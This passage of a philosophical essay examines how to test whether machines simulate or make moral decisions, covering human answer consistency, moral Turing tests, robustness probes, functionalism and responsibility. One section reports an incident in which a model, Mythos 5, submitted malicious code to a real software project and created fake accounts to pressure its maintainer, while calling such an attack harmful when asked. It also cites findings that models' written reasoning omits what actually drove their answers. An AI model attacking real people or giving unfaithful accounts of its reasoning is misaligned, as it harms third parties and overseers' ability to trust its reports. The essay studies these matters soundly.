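Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured how often people change their minds. They asked participants which of two patients should get the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, described by features such as the years of life each would gain and how many people depended on them. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and the list of features in a different order so participants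 would be less likely to recognise them. The analysis covered 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

In the second study, participants gave their own usual answer more than 99% of the time on three easy pairs, where nearly everybody agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time on three hard pairs. Only 5 of the 52 participants always gave the same answer to each of the six pairs.

These percentages are how often a person's answer matched the one they gave most often, not how often it matched their previous one. They correspond to 1 − *e* in the notation above, so the ceiling on the hard pairs is about 87%. Treating 87% as a repeat rate and putting it through the formula would give a ceiling of 93%, which is too high. If everyone were equally consistent, two answers from the same person to a hard pair would match only 0.87² + 0.13² = 77% of the time.

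The results also contradict the assumption that slips are equally likely on every question. The ceiling is about 99% for a test of easy pairs, 87% for hard pairs, and 93% for an even mixture. A program's score means little until the researcher has worked out the ceiling for that set of cases.

Many of these changes may not be slips. Participants in the second study had to confirm each choice and could go back, but they did so less than 2% of the time on the repeated pairs, so misclicks that they noticed can explain few of the changes. They also took longer over their unusual answers, averaging 13.7 seconds on one hard pair, against 9.1 for their usual answer. And they were more likely to change their answer when their other choices suggested that they gave the two patients nearly equal priority. Some may have been indifferent. An accurate simulation of an indifferent person would give each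 patient a probability of about one half of being chosen.

Who is answering affects prediction even more than how consistently they answer. On one of the hard pairs, 52.9% of all answers favoured the same patient, so a program that knows nothing about the person answering can't be right more than about 53% of the time. A program that knew each participant's usual answer could reach 86%. Boerstler and colleagues therefore warn that pooling everyone's answers, a common way of smoothing out changes in individuals' answers, can hide minority views and is a poor basis for a tool meant to reflect one person's values.

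They also trained a separate model on each session's answers and compared the models' predictions across all 5.76 million possible pairs in the second study. Two models of the same person, from different days, made the same prediction for 80% of pairs on average, while models of two different people did so for 73%. The real difference between self and stranger is probably larger than seven points, because the models of different people were trained on all of a person's sessions, whereas the models of the same person were each trained on just one. A model trained on less data is less reliable. Even for an imaginary participant who always applied a fixed list of rules, models from different sessions made the same prediction for only 89% of pairs.

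These were small American samples, and the answers did not affect any real kidney allocation. However, Boerstler and colleagues cite earlier work by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong that found an effect of roughly the same size. In that work, 8% to 20% of participants reversed their answers to dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others.

A newer problem is that some of the "human" answers may come from machines. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which up to 45% of survey submissions involved language models. Suppose a program's answers match people's own answers 70% of the time, but a fifth of the participants paste in answers from a similar program, and these match the first program's answers 95% of the time. The measured agreement will be 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 95 = 75%, which is five points too high because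 of the pasted answers.

### The moral Turing test

An answer key built from surveys has all these problems, and one built by ethicists requires someone to already know the right answers. In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed the moral Turing test, which needs no answer key. It adapts Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge questions a machine and a person without knowing which is which. In their version, the conversation is about morality, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell the two apart.

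The test's inventors suggested a comparative version, because a machine could fail the original by giving noticeably better answers than the person. In this version, the judge decides which set of answers is more moral, and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the human. But the difficulty of the test then depends on the human. Outperforming a callous or careless person would be weak evidence that a machine should be trusted to allocate transplants.

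Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz objected in 2016 to any test of morality by imitation. A machine could pass such a test by seeming like a moral person, which it might achieve by deception or by copying our faults. They wanted designers to build systems whose reasoning people can inspect and verify, so that somebody can answer for what the machine does. Their objection is strong against using the test as a safety check, but weaker against using it to test simulation, where the aim is to resemble people, faults included.

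Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues tried both versions on a language model in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024). They asked 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course to explain in a few sentences why each of ten acts was or wasn't wrong. Two raters picked the best answer for each act. GPT-4, which was then among the strongest models but is now long out of date, answered the same questions with a limit of 600 characters. Its answers averaged 405 characters, and the students' averaged 324.

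The judges were 286 American adults, from a sample chosen to be representative in age, gender and ethnicity. They read the ten pairs of answers without knowing that a computer had written any of them. For each pair, they answered ten questions, such as which answer was more virtuous and which they agreed with more. They preferred GPT-4's answers on almost every measure. Then Aharoni and colleagues revealed that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair and asked the judges which one. The judges did significantly better than chance, contrary to the researchers' prediction. So GPT-4 passed the comparative test but failed the original one, possibly for the reason that had worried Allen and his co-authors.

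Whether judges can tell the two sources apart is weak evidence about morality, because GPT-4 was not instructed to pass as human and its word choice or the length of its answers could have given it away. The quality ratings are more interesting, but they too measure something narrower than moral judgment. One of the ten acts was robbing a passer-by at gunpoint to get money for drugs. The student's answer and GPT-4's both called it wrong. The student wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent man to feed his addiction, while GPT-4 cited the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy. A judge who preferred GPT-4's answer was therefore preferring its explanation. The judges also couldn't ask follow-up questions, which were the main way to identify a machine in Turing's original game.

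Dillion and colleagues set a harder test in 2025 by comparing a newer model's advice with that of an experienced human adviser, the writer of the New York Times column The Ethicist. Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told UAB Reporter (2026) that in recent studies many ordinary people preferred an AI's ethical reasoning even to the columnist's. May doesn't infer that the models are moral experts. People can rate only the answers they see, and a system that gives plausible advice in one case may give very bad advice in the next.

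The size of that risk depends on how many cases the judges see. If a system gives good answers to all ten cases in a random sample, its true error rate could still be as high as 26%, because a system with that error rate would have a 5% chance of making no mistakes in ten cases (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, a researcher would need 299 good answers in a row, and the result would apply only to the kinds of case in the sample.

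### Changing the case

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, 2026) proposes harder tests. It distinguishes moral performance (producing acceptable answers) from moral competence (producing them because of the considerations that make them acceptable). It argues that competence is probably the best evidence that a system will keep performing well across very many cases.

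The first obstacle is that a model may give a good answer by copying reasoning from its training data (the "facsimile problem"). The remedy is to write cases that don't appear in any model's training data and that invite the wrong response. One such case combines artificial insemination with a family relationship so complicated that published discussions are unlikely to have covered it. This should mislead a model that relies on resemblance to familiar cases, but not one that works from the relevant facts.

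Another approach is to change one detail of a case at a time. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but usually not when the lie protects a surprise party. A competent judge should take account of the party, but should not change the verdict if the lie is moved from Monday to Tuesday. Models have often changed their answers in response to irrelevant details like the day. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' moral judgments, and concluded that earlier findings about those judgments could not be upheld. Haas and colleagues describe models that gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended.

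Kilov, Guyot and colleagues tested stability on a larger scale and got a better result. They asked eight recent models to list the morally relevant features of a situation rather than give a verdict. They used language models to write the situations and kept 1,000, about five for each of 200 combinations of moral theme and social setting. Then they added clutter, which was either an emotional but unrelated story, irrelevant details, or an old chat about something else. To compare a model's answers with and without the clutter, they converted each answer into a string of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how close the two strings were. Clutter often changed how many features a model listed, but the content stayed similar enough to meet the threshold they had set for all eight models and every kind of clutter.

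This method needs neither a human answer key nor a second model as judge. Kilov and colleagues compare using a second model to having students mark each other's homework. But stability alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answered "harm, fairness and trust" to everything would be perfectly stable. Kilov and colleagues rely on earlier comparisons with human answers to establish that models pick out the right features in uncluttered cases, so their conclusion can be no more reliable than those comparisons.

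A fuller test would also include changes that should matter. One simple score is

responsiveness = (share of relevant changes that alter the verdict) − (share of irrelevant changes that alter it)

Suppose a model changes its verdict in 70% of the pairs where it should and in 10% of the pairs where it shouldn't. It scores 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. A program that always gives the same verdict scores 0 − 0 = 0, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so neither constant nor random verdicts raise the score.

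Someone still has to decide which changes are relevant, and that depends on what the test is for. A sad story about a stranger's dog shouldn't affect whether Ana keeps her promise, but it might well do so. A model that ignored the story would then be the better moral judge and the worse simulation of Ana. A program should therefore give steady answers under irrelevant changes if the test is of moral competence, but vary its answers where people do if the test is of simulation. A researcher who runs one kind of test and reports the result as if it came from the other can make a failure look like a success.

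Disagreement among people creates a similar problem. Haas and colleagues stress that values vary between cultures, and suggest that developing tests suited to each may take an international effort. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds, in its summary of their work, that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and may have no stable one of its own. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models with people on detailed real-life dilemmas. The models agreed with people when people agreed with each other, but on divisive dilemmas they did not reproduce the spread of opinion and drew on a narrower range of values.

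Ordinary accuracy scores encourage this fault. If people split 60 to 40 on a dilemma, a model that always gives the majority's answer matches 60% of individuals. A model that gives each answer as often as people do matches only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%, so it scores lower even though it simulates the population better. Comparing the model's share of each answer with the population's, instead of counting individual matches, avoids this problem.

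### Checking the reasons

Two people can agree that Ana should stay to help a man even though it means letting down her friend, one because the man needs help and the other because the friend deserves to be let down. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) argue that most tests would score these answers equally because they assess only the verdict. They also object that most tests present tidy scenarios with the moral features already highlighted, and that few check whether a model can recognize when it needs more information. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar doubt that matching human judgments is an adequate test for models that will give moral advice or act on their own.

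Kilov, Hendy and colleagues instead grade models on five abilities. In the kerb case, a model should notice that the man is dizzy and alone, give this more weight than the hour, connect it to a reason such as the duty to help, reach a conclusion that fits, and recognise what it doesn't know, such as how far away the daughter is. Their findings were less favourable to the models than those of the later study of clutter. The two results are compatible, since a model can give the same incomplete list every time. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* notes that different tests define moral competence differently, which is partly why they lead to different conclusions about the same technology.

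Grading a model's stated reasons does not show whether those reasons affected its answer. A direct check is to remove a reason and ask again. Suppose a program recommends staying "because the man is alone". If the tester adds a paramedic to the scene and the program still recommends staying, the man's being alone was not necessary for the answer. It may still have contributed, because the program might have had two reasons that were each sufficient on their own. The tester should therefore remove reasons both singly and in combination, and measure how much the probability of each answer changes as well as whether the verdict changes.

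People would probably do poorly on this check too, since Mikhail's participants struggled to explain even judgments that followed a clear pattern. A program that simulates people should respond to the features that influence their judgments, whatever explanations it or they give. It would be odd to fail it for giving explanations no worse than ours. But if the aim is a system that people can trust to decide alone, it may need to explain its judgments more accurately than people explain theirs.

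*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes dropping the comparison with humans and measuring a system's moral competence by structural conditions, before anyone decides which values the system ought to have. This avoids the question of whose answers to use. But a system with coherent, cruel values could presumably satisfy purely structural conditions. Meeting them would therefore show at most that the system has some moral outlook, and testing simulation would still require comparing that outlook with ours.

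### Judgment and conduct

All these tests use questions and answers, but Ana can judge that she ought to stay and still hurry off. To find out whether a machine can also act against its own judgment, a researcher has to observe what it does in a situation and, separately, get its judgment of that situation.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared a model's judgement of an attack with its behaviour. During a cybersecurity test in July, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attack failed. AISI later gave the model a standard summary of its actions up to that point and either let it continue or asked it whether continuing would be harmful, as The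 Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes. The model often answered that the attack would be harmful when asked, but it attacked when left to continue. Stating in the summary that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attacks.

A questionnaire would have recorded only the model's verdict, which was correct. This is the clearest reason not to treat a machine's agreement with people's moral judgments as evidence about its moral decisions.

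It is less clear that the model acted *against* its judgment. In the runs where it attacked, its written reasoning often treated the target as a simulation, and attacking a simulated person harms nobody. The two sets of runs may therefore have differed in whether the model took the target to be real, rather than in its moral judgment. Ana does something similar if she is late and persuades herself that the man looks fine. AISI found that the model's mistakes all made attacking easier to justify, and that it never wrongly argued that a target was real. Honest confusion should have produced some errors of both kinds. AISI also cautions that written reasoning can't establish what caused a model's behaviour, and that the pattern may not appear outside cybersecurity tests.

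For H1, a gap between a model's judgment and its conduct counts against the model only if it differs in size from the gap in people. Suppose 90% of people would call such an attack harmful, and 5% would carry it out given the same task and opportunity. A model that called it harmful 90% of the time but carried it out 80% of the time would match people's rate of judgment, but its rate of carrying out the attack would be 75 percentage points too high.

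## Does a machine that gives the right answers make moral decisions?

Suppose a program predicts Ana's choices as well as her own consistency allows, changes its answer when a paramedic arrives, and steers a robot that stays on the kerb whenever she would. This program simulates her moral decision making about as well as anything could. Whether it also makes moral decisions depends on how it gets from the description of a case to an answer, and philosophers disagree about what that process must involve.

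### Storms and sums

The philosopher John Searle remarked in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to soak them. Even a perfectly accurate simulation makes nothing wet. Searle thought it just as odd to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything.

The usual reply is that some things actually happen when a computer simulates them. A program that simulates a clerk adding 36 and 59 gets the correct sum, 95, and two programs that simulate a game of chess have played one. Arithmetic and chess consist of steps in a certain pattern, whatever carries them out, whereas rain must be made of water.

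A moral decision is partly like a calculation and partly like a storm. A program can reach the decision's content, "stay", much as it reaches 95. But Ana's decision also keeps her on the kerb. If the program simulates Ana and the street, only a simulated man gets company, and Searle's point about the storm applies. If an engineer connects the same program to a robot's wheels, a real man gets company.

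Deciding differs from predicting, even when a program controls a robot. A program's forecast that Ana will stay is false if she leaves, whereas Ana's decision to stay settles what she will do. The same output could be a forecast in one system and a command to a robot in another. To decide, a system must therefore use its answer to settle what it does itself. Even a thermostat meets this condition, because it uses its temperature reading to settle whether it turns on the heating.

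Even arithmetic is less simple than the reply suggests, because a printed multiplication table gives 56 for 7 × 8 without multiplying anything. This rarely bothers us, since we only wanted the answer, but we often care how someone reached a moral decision. For example, the man on the kerb would probably think less of Ana if he learned that she had stayed only to annoy her friend.

### What moral functionalists claim

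Moral functionalists hold that a moral agent is anything that does the right sorts of things because its states work together in the right way, though they disagree about what that way is.

In *Artificial Morality*, Danielson (1992) treats morality as a human invention that is rational to accept. To support this, he built simple "moral robots" that did better than amoral competitors in tournaments of games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

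An invented tournament shows how moral restraint can pay. Two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who betray each other get 1 each. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets 5 and the victim gets 0. Five programs always betray. Five others can inspect an opponent's principles, and they cooperate only with programs that would cooperate with them. If every program plays every other program once, the totals are:

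- always betray: 9 × 1 = 9 points
- cooperate with cooperators: (4 × 3) + (5 × 1) = 17 points

On this view, a player is moral if it has a principle that keeps it from taking advantage of others who show the same restraint. It doesn't matter what the player is made of or whether it feels anything.

But points are a poor guide to morality. Suppose a naive program that cooperates with everyone joins the tournament. A conditional cooperator earns 3 points from it, while a program that differs only in betraying the naive player earns 5. By Danielson's standard of success, exploiting a trusting player is therefore an improvement. A theory based on mutual advantage also has trouble with the man on the kerb, who will probably never do anything for Ana in return.

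Howard and Muntean call their version "moral dispositional functionalism" in *Artificial Moral Cognition*. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. In the same way, Ana's kindness includes what she would do for strangers she never meets. A machine with her dispositions would stay with the dizzy man, even in the rain, and leave once his daughter arrived. This is closer to what people ordinarily mean by a good character than Danielson's version is. However, it is unclear whether having a disposition requires more than giving the right response in each possible situation.

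Howard and Muntean cite a 1995 paper by Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit that uses the name "moral functionalism" for a different theory, about what moral words mean. Jackson and Pettit (2023) explain in *Moral Functionalism* that a word such as "right" gets its meaning from its place in folk morality, the moral beliefs that people ordinarily share. Folk morality has three kinds of clause. Input clauses go from plain facts to moral verdicts, such as "killing is typically wrong". Internal clauses connect moral terms to each other, such as "what is best is always permissible". Output clauses connect moral beliefs to behaviour. For example, people who believe they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians.

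Let T be the whole theory, with a variable in place of each moral word. Then

*y* is right if and only if there are properties *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ such that T(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) is true and *y* has *x*ᵢ

where *x*ᵢ is the variable that replaced "right". In other words, an act is right if it has whatever property fills the "rightness" place in the theory.

Someone could accept all of this and still think that only human beings make moral decisions. But it does bear on whether a machine has learned the word "right", which for Jackson and Pettit means mastering all three kinds of clause. Mythos 5 carried out an attack that it often called harmful when asked, which suggests that it grasps the input clauses better than the output clauses. People can show the same gap, for example when someone who thinks eating meat is wrong orders steak.

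### Moral agents in other materials

The main argument for thinking that a computer could be a moral agent is as follows.

1. Having the right functional organisation is enough to make something a moral agent.
2. The same functional organisation can exist in different materials.
3. A computer can have the organisation that makes Ana a moral agent.
4. Therefore a computer can be a moral agent.

Premise 2 is known as multiple realizability. Brass and silicon cash registers are a simple example. Companies may be a more relevant example, since some philosophers count a company as a moral agent in its own right, although it consists of people, contracts and offices. But Semler (2025) points out in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that a company has conscious members, so a critic can say that any moral agency it has comes from them.

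Multiple realizability does not establish much by itself. A wheel can be made of wood or steel, but not of water. In a passage Gudmunsen quotes, Searle allows that different chemical principles might produce consciousness and thought, and calls this an empirical question. He denied only that running the right program would be enough to produce them. A defender of moral machines therefore has to argue for premises 1 and 3.

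In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth gives a reason to doubt them. He argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms and that computation may not be enough for it. If moral agency requires consciousness, a program with all of Ana's beliefs and habits of reasoning could still fail to be a moral agent. Seth thinks conscious machines are unlikely on the current path, but more plausible if AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing.

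### Block's table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could pass a conversational test of intelligence without any thought. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation short enough to fit in the test. When the judge types a sentence, the machine searches for a conversation that begins with it and replies with the next line. When the judge answers, the machine searches for a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. Every reply is sensible, but the intelligence behind the replies is entirely the programmers'.

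A moral version would be a table that stores Ana's response to every situation, including every follow-up question. It would make the same choices as she does and give the same reasons. It would also have all her dispositions, if having a disposition only means giving the right response in each situation. Howard and Muntean must therefore either accept the table as a moral agent or add a requirement about how an agent's dispositions work internally.

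Block's argument needs such a table only to be possible, because his target was the view that behaving intelligently is, by definition, being intelligent. Whether a real machine could use one depends on the table's size. If forty yes-or-no features describe each case, a table of yes-or-no verdicts needs 2⁴⁰ bits, or about 137 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. So when the range of cases is small, a tester who sees only the answers can't rule out a table. But a table of every situation that someone could describe in English would be impossibly large, so a machine that handles almost any of them must be using patterns that the cases have in common.

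Those patterns may not be the ones people use, as Klein argues against Howard and Muntean's networks. Researchers have found "adversarial examples", inputs that differ trivially from ordinary ones but make a network classify them very differently. People would not be fooled by them, which suggests that the network was relying on different patterns.

A functionalist has to decide how much internal structure to require. Too loose a requirement would count the table as a moral agent, while requiring a machine to match Ana neuron by neuron might rule out even her brother. A reasonable middle course is to require states that each affect many decisions. If Ana's friend phones to say that the move is off, one of Ana's beliefs changes, and as a result she stops watching the clock, no longer feels torn about the stranger, and has nothing to apologise for that evening. A table with twenty yes-or-no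 features, one of which is whether the promise still stands, has 1,048,576 rows. The promise stands in half of them, and nothing in the table connects those rows to the other half. Whoever filled in the table had a belief about the promise, but the table contains only that belief's effects on the answers.

Semler mentions a related requirement from the philosophy of concepts, that anyone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute. By the same requirement, a machine that can recognise a broken promise and a frightened child should be able to recognise a promise to a frightened child without a separate entry for it.

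This middle position excludes the table without requiring neurons, but it is only a minimum requirement. A program with one number for need, one for promises and a rule for comparing them would meet it, and few people would call that program a moral agent.

### Inside language models

Researchers can look for such states in a language model by changing its internal activity and seeing how its answers change. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model now long out of date. They asked it for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found that activity representing Texas occurred inside the model before it answered "Austin". When they replaced this with activity representing California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". If the model had simply stored the answer with the question,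 there would have been no such intermediate step to replace.

The same researchers also studied how the model added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum, another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two to get the right answer. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model's explanation was a different procedure, the method children learn at school of adding the units and carrying the one.

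Yanda Chen and colleagues found a similar gap in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), they added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, its written reasoning usually did not mention the hint.

These results count against the idea that language models are just giant tables. They also mean that the moral reasons a model gives, however sensible, are weak evidence of how it reached its verdict. In the experiment most relevant to Ana's case, researchers would find the state in the model that represents that the man is alone, change only that state, and see whether the verdict, the explanation and the conduct all change. If they did, the model would have at least one state with the role that Ana's concern has in her decision.

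### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's second objection to autonomous weapons doesn't depend on whether morality can be written down as rules. They argue that even a machine that always did the right thing could not do it for the right reasons. Two soldiers may both spare a prisoner, one because killing him would be wrong and the other because an officer is watching. On this objection, a machine falls even further short than the second soldier, because it has no reasons at all.

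Semler's reply is based on the standard theory of action, in which acting for a reason means acting from a suitable belief and desire. If a machine believes that helping a stranger is right, wants to do what is right, and helps because of that belief and desire, it acts for a moral reason. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that acting for reasons requires feelings, but it won't persuade someone who doubts that machines have beliefs or desires.

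Searle's Chinese room is the classic source of that doubt. He imagined sitting in a room and answering notes in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding the language. He argued that programs likewise handle symbols by their shape, and that any meaning is in the minds of the people who write and use the programs. A common reply is that the man in the room is only one part of the system, and the whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and still not understand Chinese.

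In *Do others mind?*, Tollon (2021) objects to requiring inner mental states of any kind for moral agency. We can't observe other people's minds or a machine's, so he thinks we should define moral agency by what an agent does. This seems to confuse what makes something an agent with how we find out whether it is one. A forged banknote, for example, is still a forgery even if no cashier could detect it.

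Gudmunsen accepts that moral agents need intentional states, such as beliefs and desires, but argues that these are simply functional states. He compares machines with groups. When people say that a company believes a rival will cut its prices, they mean that its parts work together in ways that others can sensibly interpret as a belief. By that standard, many artificial systems already have intentional states. Some people will take this as a reason to lower the standard for machines, while others will conclude that companies don't really believe anything.

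### Does a moral agent have to feel?

Carissa Véliz argued in 2021 that algorithms are "moral zombies". In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that works exactly as a person does but has no experiences. Véliz thinks moral agents must feel moved by moral reasons. They need some sense of what pleasure and pain are like to care about causing them, though they need not have felt every kind of pain.

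Semler argues that a moral agent needs four capacities, and that none of them requires consciousness.

- **Action.** People often drive without being aware of each press of the brake. Someone may want a marker pen to write on a whiteboard without any feeling of wanting it.
- **Moral concepts.** A being that had never felt pain could know that those in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes behaviour.
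- **Responsiveness to moral reasons.** An agent must notice what matters, treat it as counting for or against an act, and adjust its decision. Suppose that Aleks can take a short way home that would injure a bystander or a longer way that would injure nobody. He needs to notice the possible injury and treat it as a reason to take the longer way, but he doesn't need to feel anything.
- **Moral understanding.** Semler uses a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills, such as following an explanation of why an act is wrong, putting it into one's own words, and drawing the right conclusion about a similar case.

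Understanding is the hardest of the four to separate from experience. Semler points out that people can see why it is wrong to hurt an octopus without knowing what its suffering is like, and that someone who has never been a refugee can understand why being one matters. But everyone in these examples has suffered in some way. Véliz can reply that they extend what they know from their own pain, and that a being with no experiences would have nothing to extend. Semler admits that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so the claim that such a being is possible remains partly speculative.

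Psychopathy seems to support Véliz's view, because psychopaths are often good at working out what other people feel but don't share those feelings. Semler suggests instead that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly, or that other deficits, such as poor self-control, may be to blame. Psychopaths who lack shared feeling usually have other deficits too, so we can't tell from the evidence which explanation is right.

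Semler also appeals to the zombie. In this example, it has hurt someone, can explain why this was wrong, and offers to pay for the victim's treatment. Semler sees no good reason to deny that it is responsible. The argument will appeal to people who already think that functional organisation is enough. To others, the offer may look like another case of Searle's storm, because the zombie performs remorse perfectly without feeling any.

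Gudmunsen tries a different argument, that we seem able to tell who is a moral agent without first finding out who is conscious. One objection is that we do know other people are conscious, so he limits the argument to non-humans, whose consciousness is much less certain. Yet the forged banknote is a problem here too, because our uncertainty about whether a robot is conscious might only mean that we are uncertain whether it is a moral agent.

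If making moral decisions requires consciousness, that requirement would rule out present machines only if they lack consciousness, and future ones only if they could never have it.

### Whose values are they?

Gudmunsen thinks the real difficulty is making a machine that both responds to moral reasons and is autonomous. He describes a "moral decision machine" that could in principle respond to moral reasons as well as anyone might ask. But it depends on moral deference, accepting a moral view on someone else's word. Suppose Ana helps strangers only because a friend told her to, and would stop if he changed his mind. She does the right thing, but she is acting on his moral view. Gudmunsen argues that machines that defer in this way are not responsible for what they do, and that designed machines in general lack autonomy, though some special kinds of design might avoid the problem.

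Moral functionalism faces a difficulty if a robot's autonomy depends on where its values came from. Two robots could be identical down to the last transistor even though an engineer chose the first robot's values one by one and the second robot's values evolved over thousands of generations in an artificial environment. If only the second is autonomous, then something other than its present organisation makes it a moral agent, because the first has the same organisation. A functionalist would have to say that both are autonomous or that neither is. The test of autonomy could be whether a robot can now examine and revise its values, wherever they came from.

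People don't choose their first values either. Parents and teachers shape a child's values on purpose, and we still hold the child responsible as an adult. If design rules out autonomy, designing a machine must differ in some important way from bringing up a child. One candidate is the amount of control, since a parent's plans often fail and a child meets many influences that the parent did not choose. Language model developers are somewhere between the engineer and the parent, because they shape a model's values through training but can't predict everything it will do.

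Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) deny that current AI systems have genuine agency or autonomy, but do not rule out that future systems could. They argue that current systems work within the rigid limits of pre-programmed objectives, can't authentically shape their engagement with the world, and lack the critical self-reflection that full autonomy requires. The first reason fits language models poorly, since nobody programmed Mythos 5 to create fake accounts. In 2017, Klein reviewed a chapter that also held that all machines pursue goals set by their programmers, and called this a minority position even then. The lack of self-reflection is a more serious objection. A model can write a thoughtful criticism of its own values, but the studies of stated reasons leave it unclear whether such criticism has any effect.

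Gudmunsen's solution is to let artificial agents evolve, as in artificial life, a field in which researchers build populations of simple digital organisms that reproduce and change. He hopes some would come to respond to moral reasons of their own accord. Howard and Muntean's networks also evolve, but towards their trainers' labels, so they end up with the trainers' values and lack the independence Gudmunsen wants.

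### Who is responsible?

Many philosophers connect moral agency with responsibility. In *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, Kenneth Himma links moral agency to being accountable for one's acts, which requires choosing them freely. Gudmunsen requires that the agent control its actions and know their relevant consequences.

If a care robot walks past the man on the kerb and he then collapses, its engineers may have had no way to foresee this, and its owner may have been elsewhere. Tollon thinks that in some cases like this a machine could be responsible although no human is, even if nobody can punish it. But a machine isn't responsible just because no person is. When a healthy tree falls on a car, no person is responsible, and neither is the tree. Tollon would need to show that the robot meets the conditions for responsibility and the tree does not, which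 leads back to the questions about beliefs, feelings and autonomy.

The law also has ways to deal with harm when no person is to blame. It can make the robot's manufacturer pay, much as it can make a dog's owner pay for a bite without deciding whether the dog is a moral agent. Blame is harder to apply to a robot, because people blame each other partly to make the other person feel guilty, which would be pointless with a robot that feels nothing. Semler accepts that some of our ways of praising and blaming would be out of place, but holds that a machine without feelings could still deserve praise if it helped because helping was right.

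### Short of full agency

A machine can have some features of a moral agent without having all of them. James Moor's four grades of ethical agent, from 2006, are useful for describing how close a given machine is to full moral agency.

| Grade | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Its use has good or bad effects | A watch that reminds its owner of appointments |
| Implicit ethical agent | Its designers built a moral concern into it | A cockpit alarm that warns of a coming crash |
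| Explicit ethical agent | It identifies morally relevant information and works out what to do | The Andersons' medicine robot |
| Full ethical agent | It does this and has consciousness, intentionality and free will | A human adult |

A table of Ana's past choices is at most an implicit ethical agent, because any moral quality in its answers comes from her. A language model is a better candidate for an explicit ethical agent than the medicine robot, because it doesn't need an overseer to supply the morally relevant facts. The main reason for doubt is that the facts it cites may not be the ones that produce its decision.

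Moor thought that researchers should aim for explicit ethical agents and leave open whether machines could ever be full ones. Beavers (2011) worries that this distinction won't last. If engineers define morality as a procedure that a machine can carry out, then an explicit agent already does everything that morality requires, and conscience and accountability no longer matter. He regards this result as a form of nihilism. Anyone who treats a passed test as proof of moral agency faces this danger. But just as one can say that a program plays chess without saying that it enjoys winning, one can call a machine an explicit ethical agent without accepting that definition of morality.

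The grades are least helpful near the top, where Moor groups consciousness, intentionality and free will together. Semler's imagined robot has beliefs, desires and moral understanding but no experiences, so it exceeds the requirements for an explicit ethical agent without being a full ethical agent. Czyszczoń (2025) considers whether the grades are useful for regulating AI in the European Union, and would keep them but add criteria about a system's relationships with people.

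Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen instead use two separate scales, one for autonomy and one for sensitivity to moral considerations. An autopilot has a lot of autonomy and almost no moral sensitivity. MedEthEx is the reverse, since it takes a patient's refusal of treatment into account but only gives advice. High autonomy with low sensitivity is the most worrying combination in a care robot, because it could go anywhere by itself and fail to detect that the man on the kerb needed help.

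## Can a model of human judgment tell us what is right?

H1 is about how people decide, but most people who want a moral machine want one that decides well. For example, a hospital that lets a program ration ventilators does not want it to reproduce the errors of a tired triage officer. Records of human judgment are evidence about how people decide (*f*), but inferring how people ought to decide (*g*) from those records requires a further argument.

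### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume argued in 1739 that no moral conclusion follows from factual premises alone. Here is an inference of the kind he had in mind:

1. Nine people in ten would stay with the man on the kerb.
2. Therefore Ana ought to stay.

The premise could be true and the conclusion false. The conclusion would follow if we added a second premise, that Ana ought to do whatever nine people in ten would do. But that is itself a moral claim, and a poor one, because large majorities have approved of wrongs in the past.

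In *Can't Bottom-up Artificial Moral Agents Make Moral Judgements?*, Boyles (2024) applies Hume's gap to machines that learn or evolve their morality. Such a machine gets its moral ideas by collecting facts from its surroundings, so Boyles argues that its verdicts have no proper moral grounding, even if they sound right. He had already made the same argument against machines whose programmers supply the principles. Those machines have a model of the world, which contains facts, and a utility function, which ranks outcomes. Boyles thinks nothing can connect the two without deriving an "ought" from an "is".

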